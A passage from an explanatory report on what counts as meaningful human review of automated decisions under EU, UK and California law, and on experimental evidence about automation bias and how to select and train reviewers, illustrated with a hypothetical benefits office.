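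The authority has applied similar ideas to the state. In its advice to the Dutch government, it accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have first dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In an August 2025 letter about the tax administration's selection tools, it added that being selected must not automatically have other significant effects (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). A benefits office could therefore let a system choose which 1,000 files to examine, but it would have a problem if the selection also froze a payment or put a fraud marker on the claimant's record that other departments acted on.

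### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The test is much like the old one, but failing it now has milder consequences. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from prohibition to safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

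In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the regulator (the ICO) says that a reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also be "suitably trained and qualified", which means understanding how the system reaches its results, what those results mean, and where it can fail or do harm. Finally, they should consider the relevant data and anything else the decision is based on.

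The part about training and qualifications is more demanding than the single word "competence" in the European guidelines. A reviewer who knows benefits law thoroughly but has never heard that the system misreads insurance payouts would not meet it. The part about data may be less demanding. Read literally, it covers what the decision was based on, and the system did not base its recommendation on the insurer's letter. The list is not exhaustive, so the ICO could still object to a reviewer who left the letter unopened, but that objection would be easier to make under the European guidelines or the Dutch draft.

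Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count either, since it happens long before anyone's case arises. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because a reviewer may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

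The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final text will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

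### One hiring round with real and token review

The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most of the employers thought otherwise, and told the ICO that their hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves.

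The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

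Suppose 300 people apply, and the tool marks 60 green, 90 amber and 150 red. The manager reads the answers of all the green candidates and 40 of the amber ones, so 100 people get a real review. For the other 200, the manager only clicks to confirm the tool's result, so the decision is still automated. If the employer reports that a manager reviewed every application, that is legally true for only a third of them.

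The same manager, with the same training and the same power to put a red candidate through, gives applicants in one group a meaningful review and those in the other a token one. The legal test applies to each decision, so an employer that proves its managers are well qualified has shown only that they could have carried out a meaningful review.

The employer can have the manager weigh up all 300 applications, as in another ICO example, where a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers and can also see their CVs. If a proper reading takes six minutes, this adds 20 hours of work. Alternatively, the employer can accept that 200 of the decisions are automated and give those rejected candidates the legal safeguards. If a tenth of them ask for a human review, this adds two hours.

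UK law allows the second option, and employers will find it tempting, but it protects fewer people because a wrongly rejected candidate has to suspect a mistake and then ask for a review. In the EU, the employer would first have to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, for example by showing that automation was necessary for entering into a contract.

Thirty employers are not a representative sample, but their accounts give reason for caution about self-reported oversight. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Many of those checks may be sound, but an employer whose manager glanced at 150 red candidates could also have truthfully reported checking the outputs.

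### What California expects a reviewer to know and do

The regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 define automated decision-making technology as tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

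The rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They cover businesses above certain thresholds but not public bodies, so they would apply to a large bank but not to a benefits office. A business without a qualifying reviewer must notify people before it uses the tool, explain on request how it works, and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

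California requires less competence than the ICO does. A loan officer who knows what a score of 610 means and how to weigh it would seem to qualify, even without knowing how the model works or where it tends to fail. California is clearer about what information the officer must consider. They must analyse anything else that is relevant, so they can't ignore a payslip that contradicts the score.

The authority requirement is stricter than a general power to override, because the reviewer must be able to change the decision based on their own analysis. An officer who may override only when a second system agrees would probably not meet it. However, the definition sets no minimum time per case and does not protect reviewers from targets. A bank could satisfy the wording on paper with an officer who has 90 seconds for each loan, although a regulator might well doubt that anyone can analyse a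 file in that time.

One way to avoid offering an opt-out is to let people appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet similar conditions and consider the person's submissions. This resembles the UK safeguards more than the Dutch approach, because a person may be refused a loan before anyone competent looks at the case.

### The duty to inquire

Apart from privacy law, public decision-makers in the UK have a duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords set out this duty in 1976, in a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council about the organisation of schools. Courts developed the duty long before AI, so applying it to officials who sign AI recommendations means reasoning by analogy.

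If the benefits office were in England, the right question in the cook's case would be whether the cook was still entitled to help with the rent. Asking only whether the recommendation looked plausible would not be enough. Reasonable steps would surely include opening a letter already in the file, and might include a telephone call. If the office already knew that its system misread insurance payouts, a reviewer who accepted a large deposit as income without looking further would be harder to defend.

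The duty is limited because courts leave the extent of an inquiry largely to the public body, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A court would probably not intervene if a reviewer spent ten minutes on the file and missed a subtle point. Someone who receives a wrong benefits decision can also usually appeal to a tribunal, which decides entitlement afresh and has little need to examine how the official reached the decision. The duty therefore matters most where no such appeal exists.

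It is still useful because it applies whether or not a decision counts as solely automated. An official can be involved enough to take a decision outside Article 22A and still have made too few inquiries.

A related case suggests that public bodies must check the system as well as individual decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its statutory equality duty required. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software. Similarly, a benefits office could not rely on four careful reviewers if it had never asked whether its system made more mistakes about some groups than others.

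### Evidence that a review was real

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, so a genuine review that leaves no record is still a legal risk. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, ran into this problem. In its response to the regulator, it said one of the concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it did.

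Under the European guidelines, organisations should record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which analyses a system's risks to people. Under the ICO's draft, they should record how the human was involved in the decision. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) can help to find gaps, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance test. The table shows what would help an organisation most and what would prove little without further support.

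| What the organisation has to show | Strong evidence | Weak evidence on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The review came before the effect | Times of the recommendation, the human decision and the stopped payment | A right to appeal afterwards |
| The reviewer considered the case | Documents opened, further information obtained, and a short reason specific to the case | A signature or a click on "approve" |
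| The reviewer was competent | Training on this system and its known errors, and cases decided well without it | A job title or a certificate from a general AI course |
| The reviewer had authority | A written power to decide, and records of what happened to overrides | An override button |
| The reviewer had time | Caseload and working hours, with the time spent on each case | An average time per case |
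| The organisation examined the system | Error rates, including for different groups, and changes made after reviewers reported faults | The provider's assurance that the system is accurate |

Average review times can mislead because the legal test applies to each decision. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office spends half an hour on each of 50 difficult files and 20 seconds on each of the other 200. The average is more than six minutes per case, which looks adequate in a report, but the log would show 200 decisions that the reviewer almost certainly made from the summary screen, possibly including the cook's.

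Records of accepted recommendations matter more than records of overrides. Many offices require a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the system, so they have no reasons on file for the decisions that someone might challenge as automated. A sentence such as "deposit is wages from a second job, payslip checked" would be good evidence that a person decided to stop a payment. Requiring reasons for agreement would also even out the work, since reviewers could no longer avoid writing an explanation by agreeing. At one minute each, 1,000 reasons a month would take the four reviewers about 17 hours in total. If reviewers paste in the same sentence every time, the records will be evidence against the office's claim that a person made the decisions.

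The override rate can prompt an investigation but can't decide its outcome. The Dutch draft suggests tracking it as a starting point, together with complaints and objections from the people affected. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. An office that tracks overrides to prove its reviewers are free to disagree should therefore tell them who will see the data and keep individual override counts out of their appraisals.

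## Choosing reviewers: how experience affects deference

The AI Act leaves the benefits office to decide who is competent to review its system's recommendations. Research on doctors partly supports choosing the longest-serving staff. Newcomers tend to follow wrong advice more often than veterans do, but veterans still follow a lot of it, and the evidence from other professions is much less consistent.

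### The mammography experiment of 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale for findings on breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

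| Experience | Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the advice was right | Images rated correctly when the advice was wrong | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a study in which the most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience. When the AI's advice was wrong, they were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still misread most of those mammograms. Thomas Dratsch, who led the study, had expected wrong advice to affect the least experienced radiologists and was surprised that it also affected the most experienced.

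The middle group did only five percentage points better than the newcomers on the wrong suggestions, so promoting people into the reviewer's job after a few years may do little to reduce deference. Whatever protected the veterans apparently takes a long time to acquire, although the size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only five of them.

When the advice was right, the three groups barely differed. In the benefits office, 94% of recommendations are right, so a manager who watched a first-year reviewer and a veteran for an ordinary week might see no difference between them.

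Suppose, for illustration, that the office's two first-year reviewers reject 19.8% of the wrong recommendations and its two veterans reject 45.5%. Together, the four would save about 20 of the 60 claimants from a wrongful stop. If the office replaced the first-year reviewers with two more veterans, it would save about 27. The change would be worthwhile because seven more people a month would keep their rent money, but 33 would still lose theirs.

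These percentages don't measure deference alone. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images with wrong suggestions the newcomers would have misread without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated AI, not a deployed tool. The simulated AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, which is hopefully more often than a deployed tool would be.

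### False alarms and missed warnings

A later experiment on brain scans avoids the first problem because each doctor also read the scans without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. The tool had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

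Three of the radiologists were residents, doctors still in specialist training, with a year or less in neuroradiology. Without the tool, they rated the sites of its false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, but in only 7 when they saw the alarms. The three very experienced radiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the tool. The middle group's count fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, up from 9 without the tool, while the other groups' recommendations barely changed.

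The residents may have lacked knowledge as well as confidence, even though both they and the veterans scored 19 when they worked alone. The residents also missed 31% of the real aneurysms on their own, so some of their "certainly normal" ratings may have come from people who hadn't noticed anything. Such a reader has little basis for rejecting an alarm.

The tool also helped the residents more than anyone else. With it they found every aneurysm but correctly cleared fewer patients, 66% instead of 81%. With so few readers, that drop could be due to chance. An employer who kept newcomers away from such a tool would lose a real benefit.

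The benefits office would gain less from this. Its system only recommends stopping payments, so each of the 60 wrong recommendations is a false alarm. A first-year reviewer there has to dismiss false alarms, the part of the job that the residents in Kim and colleagues' study did badly.

Experience may protect people less when a system misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published a pilot study of ten people who read mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% with the tool in cases where it had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked slightly less at those images.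 On images where the tool raised a false alarm, they cleared healthy patients more often with the tool than without it.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) caution against generalising from the mammography results. They cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, which found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. People who work with a reliable alarm for years may learn to stop looking when it is quiet, though this explanation is conjecture.

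Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person never consults contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. A veteran who has stopped opening attachments and a newcomer who reads the insurer's letter but trusts the system more would both stop the cook's rent payment.

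### Doctors compared with everyone else

Comparisons of doctors with lay people have had mixed results on whether belonging to a profession affects deference to AI, although if years in the profession matter, belonging to it should matter more. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians were more resilient to AI errors than lay people, but both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The effect was particularly strong when physicians first saw an explanation written by a language model.

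Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues found no such resilience in doctors. In their experiments, an AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors kept believing that the treatment worked even when patients recovered just as often without it. Digital Health Insights reports that the results closely matched those of an earlier experiment with lay people. The doctors had to judge from a series of outcomes whether a made-up classification was any good, and medical training may give little practice at that.

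Experts can also defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, though extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of what they had already seen.

There is also some evidence that length of service is a poor guide within medicine. Evolution AI, a software vendor, summarises a study in which neither years of experience, subspecialty training nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists AI would help and which it would harm. This account is second-hand and its source has a commercial interest, so it shouldn't outweigh the two experiments that measured a difference. But those experiments had only five and three radiologists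 in their most experienced groups, which is too few to base a staffing policy on.

### Recruiters and lenders

The largest experiment with working professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

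About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Those who worked alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

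Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice every time. They let some of the AI's bias affect their decisions and ignored much of its useful information. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that algorithm aversion (rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement) affected the professionals more than automation bias did.

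Of the 1,411 professionals, 44% had more than five years' experience. The experiment compared types of AI, not lengths of service, so it doesn't show whether the more experienced professionals did better. Its results do cast doubt on whether having professionals as reviewers is a sufficient safeguard.

Experts may also choose which advice to follow. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. This could hurt the school cook, because a caseworker who has caught dozens of claimants with undeclared income may think a large unexplained deposit looks like those earlier cases and take the system's recommendation as confirmation.

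In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) directly studied hiring experience. In their University of Washington study, 528 people recruited online screened applicants for 16 occupations, producing 1,526 usable decisions. Participants had four minutes in each round to pick three of five candidates. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships.

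Without advice, or with even-handed advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant picked mostly White candidates was 90%. The chance was 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates for those jobs. When the bias was milder, the researchers could not detect a difference between participants' choices and the AI's.

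Previous experience of hiring or managing people did not help predict who followed the AI. This result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were members of the public, many with only a little experience, rather than career recruiters. Even people who called the recommendations poor often moved towards them.

Experience would not help much here because the four candidates were equally qualified. No single choice was a mistake, and the bias could only show up across many choices, so even a veteran who read each file perfectly would miss it. Finding it requires systemic oversight, which hiring more senior reviewers cannot replace.

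### Cadets and teachers

The strongest result in favour of a trained group comes from students. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

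In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that, when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets were no better at accepting right advice, which they rejected in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public.

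The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The gap in resistance to wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the scores themselves predicted little. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so whether the cadets' skill explains their resistance is still an open question.

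The cadets also responded more than the public to information about how thoroughly their adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets had studied AI as part of their education, which may explain the difference, but the surveys were also three years apart, and public familiarity with AI had grown in between.

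All the cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet started their careers as officers. If they really are better calibrated than other people their age, long service can't explain it.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an experiment that rules out lack of skill as an explanation for deference. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with its five parts already labelled correct or incorrect and a recommended mark of five out of ten. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. In one version four parts were correct, so the fair mark was eight and the recommended five was harsh. In the other only one part was correct, so the fair mark was two and the five was generous.

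Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that on the harsh version, teachers' marks ended up an average of 1.384 points from the fair one when they thought a colleague had set the original mark, and 1.584 points when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.3 points to that distance, or 22% of the gap under the human label. On the generous version, the label made no detectable difference. Monash University's *AI blind spot* also reports that teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed it came from an AI.

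The benefits system's errors are all harsh, because each would take money from someone entitled to it. If caseworkers resemble these teachers, the AI label matters most in the cases the review is meant to catch. One possible reason is that the teachers took severity as a sign of competence. In ratings they gave afterwards, they judged the AI less able than a colleague, but by a smaller margin when its mark was severe. Caseworkers might make the same assumption about a recommendation to stop a payment.

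However, most of the gap had nothing to do with AI. A colleague's wrong mark influenced teachers almost as much as the AI's did, even though the right answer was on the screen and took only a moment to work out.

The AI label had a clear effect on deference among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was too small to detect among older teachers, those with only a first degree, and those less confident with technology. The estimates overlap, so Goulas and colleagues don't treat the differences between these groups as established. Still, a manager choosing reviewers might well have picked the highly qualified teachers who were confident with technology.

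These experiments make it reasonable to expect newcomers to defer more when a case needs a trained eye, as in reading scans. They give no basis for assuming that long-serving reviewers will resist wrong advice or make good use of right advice. They also leave out fear of superiors, which could make junior staff defer far more at work than in an anonymous experiment.

### Three kinds of knowledge

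A benefits office can separate the different things that "experience" covers. A reviewer needs to know the subject, know the system's limits, and be able to decide the case unaided. People acquire these in different ways, and long service guarantees only some familiarity with the subject.

Subject knowledge means knowing the rules and the facts that matter under them, such as the rule on insurance payouts in the cook's case. It isn't enough by itself. The Greek teachers had all the subject knowledge their task required, and many still left the mark too low.

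Knowing the system's limits means knowing what it reads, what it ignores and where it tends to fail. A general warning is probably not enough, since the recruiters and lenders who were told that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed it anyway. The benefits reviewers could use much more specific information, for example that the system reads bank records but not scanned attachments, and that it often mistakes insurance payouts for income. They would then know which document to open. Reviewers who know where the system is reliable also have less reason to reject its advice there.

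A reviewer who can decide unaided can start from the file, with no recommendation, and reach a decision they can defend. Besides knowing the rules, they have to notice when the size of a deposit needs explaining, look for an explanation, and recognise when the file doesn't contain one. A reviewer without this ability can only judge whether the recommendation seems plausible, and wrong recommendations usually seem plausible too.

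Three people might apply for a reviewer's job. A team leader has 20 years' service but last decided a rent-support claim eight years ago, under different rules. An analyst has studied the system's errors for a year but has never decided a claim. A first-year caseworker has spent ten months deciding rent-support claims in an office that had no such system. The team leader outranks the others, but the caseworker is probably the closest to being ready, and could learn the system's known errors from the analyst in an afternoon.

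### California's rule on refusing medical care

Most laws that mandate human review require reviewers to be competent but don't name a qualification. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It applies to health plans and disability insurers that use AI or other software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide that treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

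The licence is a minimum that anyone can check. The second half of the requirement ties competence to the case, regardless of seniority. A dermatologist with 30 years in practice would have trouble showing competence to refuse a heart operation, while a recently qualified cardiologist might show it easily.

The law also deliberately restricts only refusals, so an insurer may let software approve a request. This reserves scarce and expensive experts for decisions where a mistake would leave a patient without treatment. Wrongly approved treatment costs insurers money and raises everyone's premiums, but insurers have a strong incentive to prevent their own losses, while patients who need an operation are much less able to protect themselves.

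As a model for choosing reviewers, SB 1120 covers two of the three kinds of knowledge fairly well. A licensed specialist should know the subject and be able to assess a patient without software. The law requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically, but it doesn't require the specialist to know where that software tends to fail. A licence also doesn't prove that a review took place. The hiring manager who only glanced at the red candidates had been trained too.

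### A role specification for the benefits office

Caseworkers have no equivalent of a medical licence, so the office would have to create one. It could authorise people by type of claim, whatever their grade, so that someone might be allowed to stop rent support but not disability payments. The office would keep a list of who could sign which decisions. The table sets out what a reviewer of rent-support cases should be able to do.

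| Kind of knowledge | What the reviewer can do | Evidence before authorisation | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Apply the current rules on income, savings and payments that the office must disregard | Recent rent-support decisions that a specialist has checked | Grade or years of service |
| The system's limits | Explain what the system reads and ignores, and where to look for its known errors | A walk through past errors, showing which document would have revealed each one | A certificate from a general AI course |
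| Deciding the case unaided | Reach a decision from the file, give reasons, and notice what is missing | Closed cases decided with the recommendation hidden | Past decisions made with the recommendation on the screen |

The last row matters most, and offices are most likely to skip it. Because 94% of recommendations are right, someone who has accepted 3,000 of them may have an excellent record without ever having decided a claim themselves. The office should choose closed cases in which an appeal or a specialist has since settled the right answer, including some where the decisive document is easy to overlook.

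A further set of closed cases, this time with the recommendation visible, would show how candidates respond to advice. The office needs to measure both the share of wrong recommendations that a candidate rejects (the detection rate) and the share of correct ones that a candidate rejects (the false override rate). The false override rate matters because so many of the professionals in these experiments discarded good advice.

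Suppose the office gives two candidates 40 cases, ten of them with a wrong recommendation. A veteran rejects eight of the ten wrong recommendations and nine of the 30 correct ones. A newcomer rejects six of the wrong ones and one of the correct ones. In a normal month each would decide 250 cases, about 15 of them with a wrong recommendation. At these rates the veteran would prevent 12 wrongful stops, three more than the newcomer, but would also wrongly continue about 70 payments, compared with the newcomer's eight.

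The veteran is the better choice only if one wrongful stop is worse than about 21 payments wrongly continued. An office could reasonably think so when people may lose their homes. It could also ask the veteran to review the nine mistaken overrides, which may share a cause that is easy to fix, such as an outdated rule. Ten wrong recommendations are too few to show with any confidence that a reviewer who rejects eight is better than one who rejects six, so the test is more useful for screening out people who reject only one or two than for ranking those who do well.

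One person doesn't need to have all of these qualities. The analyst could supply the knowledge of the system's limits, as in the team that the Dutch draft guidance suggests. But the person who signs must be able to decide unaided. If only a colleague can do that, the colleague is the real reviewer, and only in the cases where someone thinks to ask.

### When a junior reviewer is acceptable

First-year staff can review the types of claim on which they have passed the same test as everyone else. Excluding them for short service would be hard to justify from the evidence. The office would lose reviewers whose knowledge of the current rules may be fresher than a team leader's, and it would have nobody to take over when the veterans retire.

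Newcomers should record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, at least at first. The Columbia University research found more deference among both clinicians and lay people who saw the AI's answer first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten radiology residents first read mammograms alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings. They changed 9.7% of their readings, and the share of suspicious findings they recognised rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against a panel of experts, suggesting that they took some useful advice without always deferring to the AI. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's output first, so it can't show how much of this was due to the order.

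Deciding first takes longer. If it took three more minutes for each of a newcomer's 250 cases, it would add 12.5 hours of work a month. The office could save time by sending newcomers fewer cases, or by dropping the requirement for a type of claim once their record is good.

An office might instead borrow the lopsided design of SB 1120. A newcomer without authorisation could continue a payment alone, but would need an authorised colleague to approve a stop. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which only disagreeing with the system needs a signature. It protects claimants well, provided that the colleague also opens the file. But it would nearly double the authorised reviewers' caseload, because the two newcomers handle 500 cases a month and the system's recommendation is correct in about 470 of them. The arrangement makes sense for a newcomer's first few weeks, or for the claims where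 a wrongful stop would do the most damage.

Newcomers should not review types of claim they have never decided without the system, or cases that depend on a judgement for which the office has no settled answer, such as whether a claimant's explanation is believable. They also should not review cases in the weeks after the provider changes the system, when the list of known errors may be out of date and an independent view of the case is the only protection left. Preparing such a case and proposing a decision is still a good way for a newcomer to learn, but the office should record the colleague who decides it as the reviewer and give that colleague time to read the file.

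## Training reviewers and keeping their skills

The AI Act will require the benefits office to train its reviewers but leaves the content of the training open. A programme for a first-year caseworker could have five steps:

1. Decide closed claims from the file, with no recommendation, and compare the results with a specialist's.
2. Learn what the system reads, what it ignores and where it tends to fail.
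3. Review closed claims with the recommendation showing, including some that the system really got wrong, and find out afterwards which those were.
4. Carry out an override and an escalation from start to finish in a practice copy of the software.
5. Pass a test on fresh cases before deciding live ones.

The third step has the best experimental support. The second is the easiest to buy as a course, but there is little evidence that it is enough by itself.

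### Practice without the system

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for starting with unaided work, writing about industrial control rooms. She argued that people usually take over from an automatic process because something has gone wrong with it, so they need more skill than the average operator and a lighter workload. The benefits reviewers have to take over in this way 60 times a month.

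It is harder to say how much unaided practice protects people against wrong advice, because every participant in the training experiments described next had it, leaving no group without it for comparison. The office can at least check whether trainees are learning the job by comparing their first 20 decisions with their last 20.

### Warnings compared with experience

Telling people that a system makes mistakes takes little effort, but letting them experience a mistake seems to work better. The main evidence comes from experiments in Berlin between 2006 and 2010, in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

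In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 students practise finding and fixing faults by hand, then warned them that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training. In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The two groups did about equally well when the aid missed another fault later in the session, so the students who had only been warned had apparently learned from the first miss.

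The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students in that experiment later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent.

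Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis from an automated aid helps people reject the next. They warned all 88 students to cross-check the aid. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier error. At those rates, a benefits reviewer who sees 15 wrong recommendations a month would accept about three after a warning alone, and fewer than one after also experiencing an error. Real claims are messier than a simulation, so results in the office would probably be somewhat worse.

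Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. In the cook's case, this would mean opening the insurer's letter without registering that it was about a flood. Trainees should therefore write down what a document shows, since a log of opened files would not reveal this kind of mistake.

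*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review also published in 2010, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the 44 students who had experienced a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But it is too pessimistic as advice to employers, because reducing the number who make this mistake from nine to two would be well worth a few days of training.

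For the benefits office, these experiments suggest that trainees should practise on every known kind of error. A trainee who has seen only misread insurance payouts may still accept a recommendation to stop someone's benefits when the system has counted the same savings account twice. The Berlin experiments compared failures of different functions, so they don't show whether learning transfers between two kinds of wrong recommendation. But the office already has examples in its appeals and past overrides, and adding a few more to the training takes little work.

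Practice on errors can also make people too suspicious. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students trusted the aid much less after one failure and regained that trust only slowly over the next 15 correct diagnoses. If half the practice cases contain an error, a trainee may start live work expecting errors everywhere. Rejecting an extra 5% of correct recommendations would wrongly continue about 12 more payments each month. The last practice session should therefore contain errors at the real rate of 6%, and the trainee should know that rate.

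### What a general AI course leaves undone

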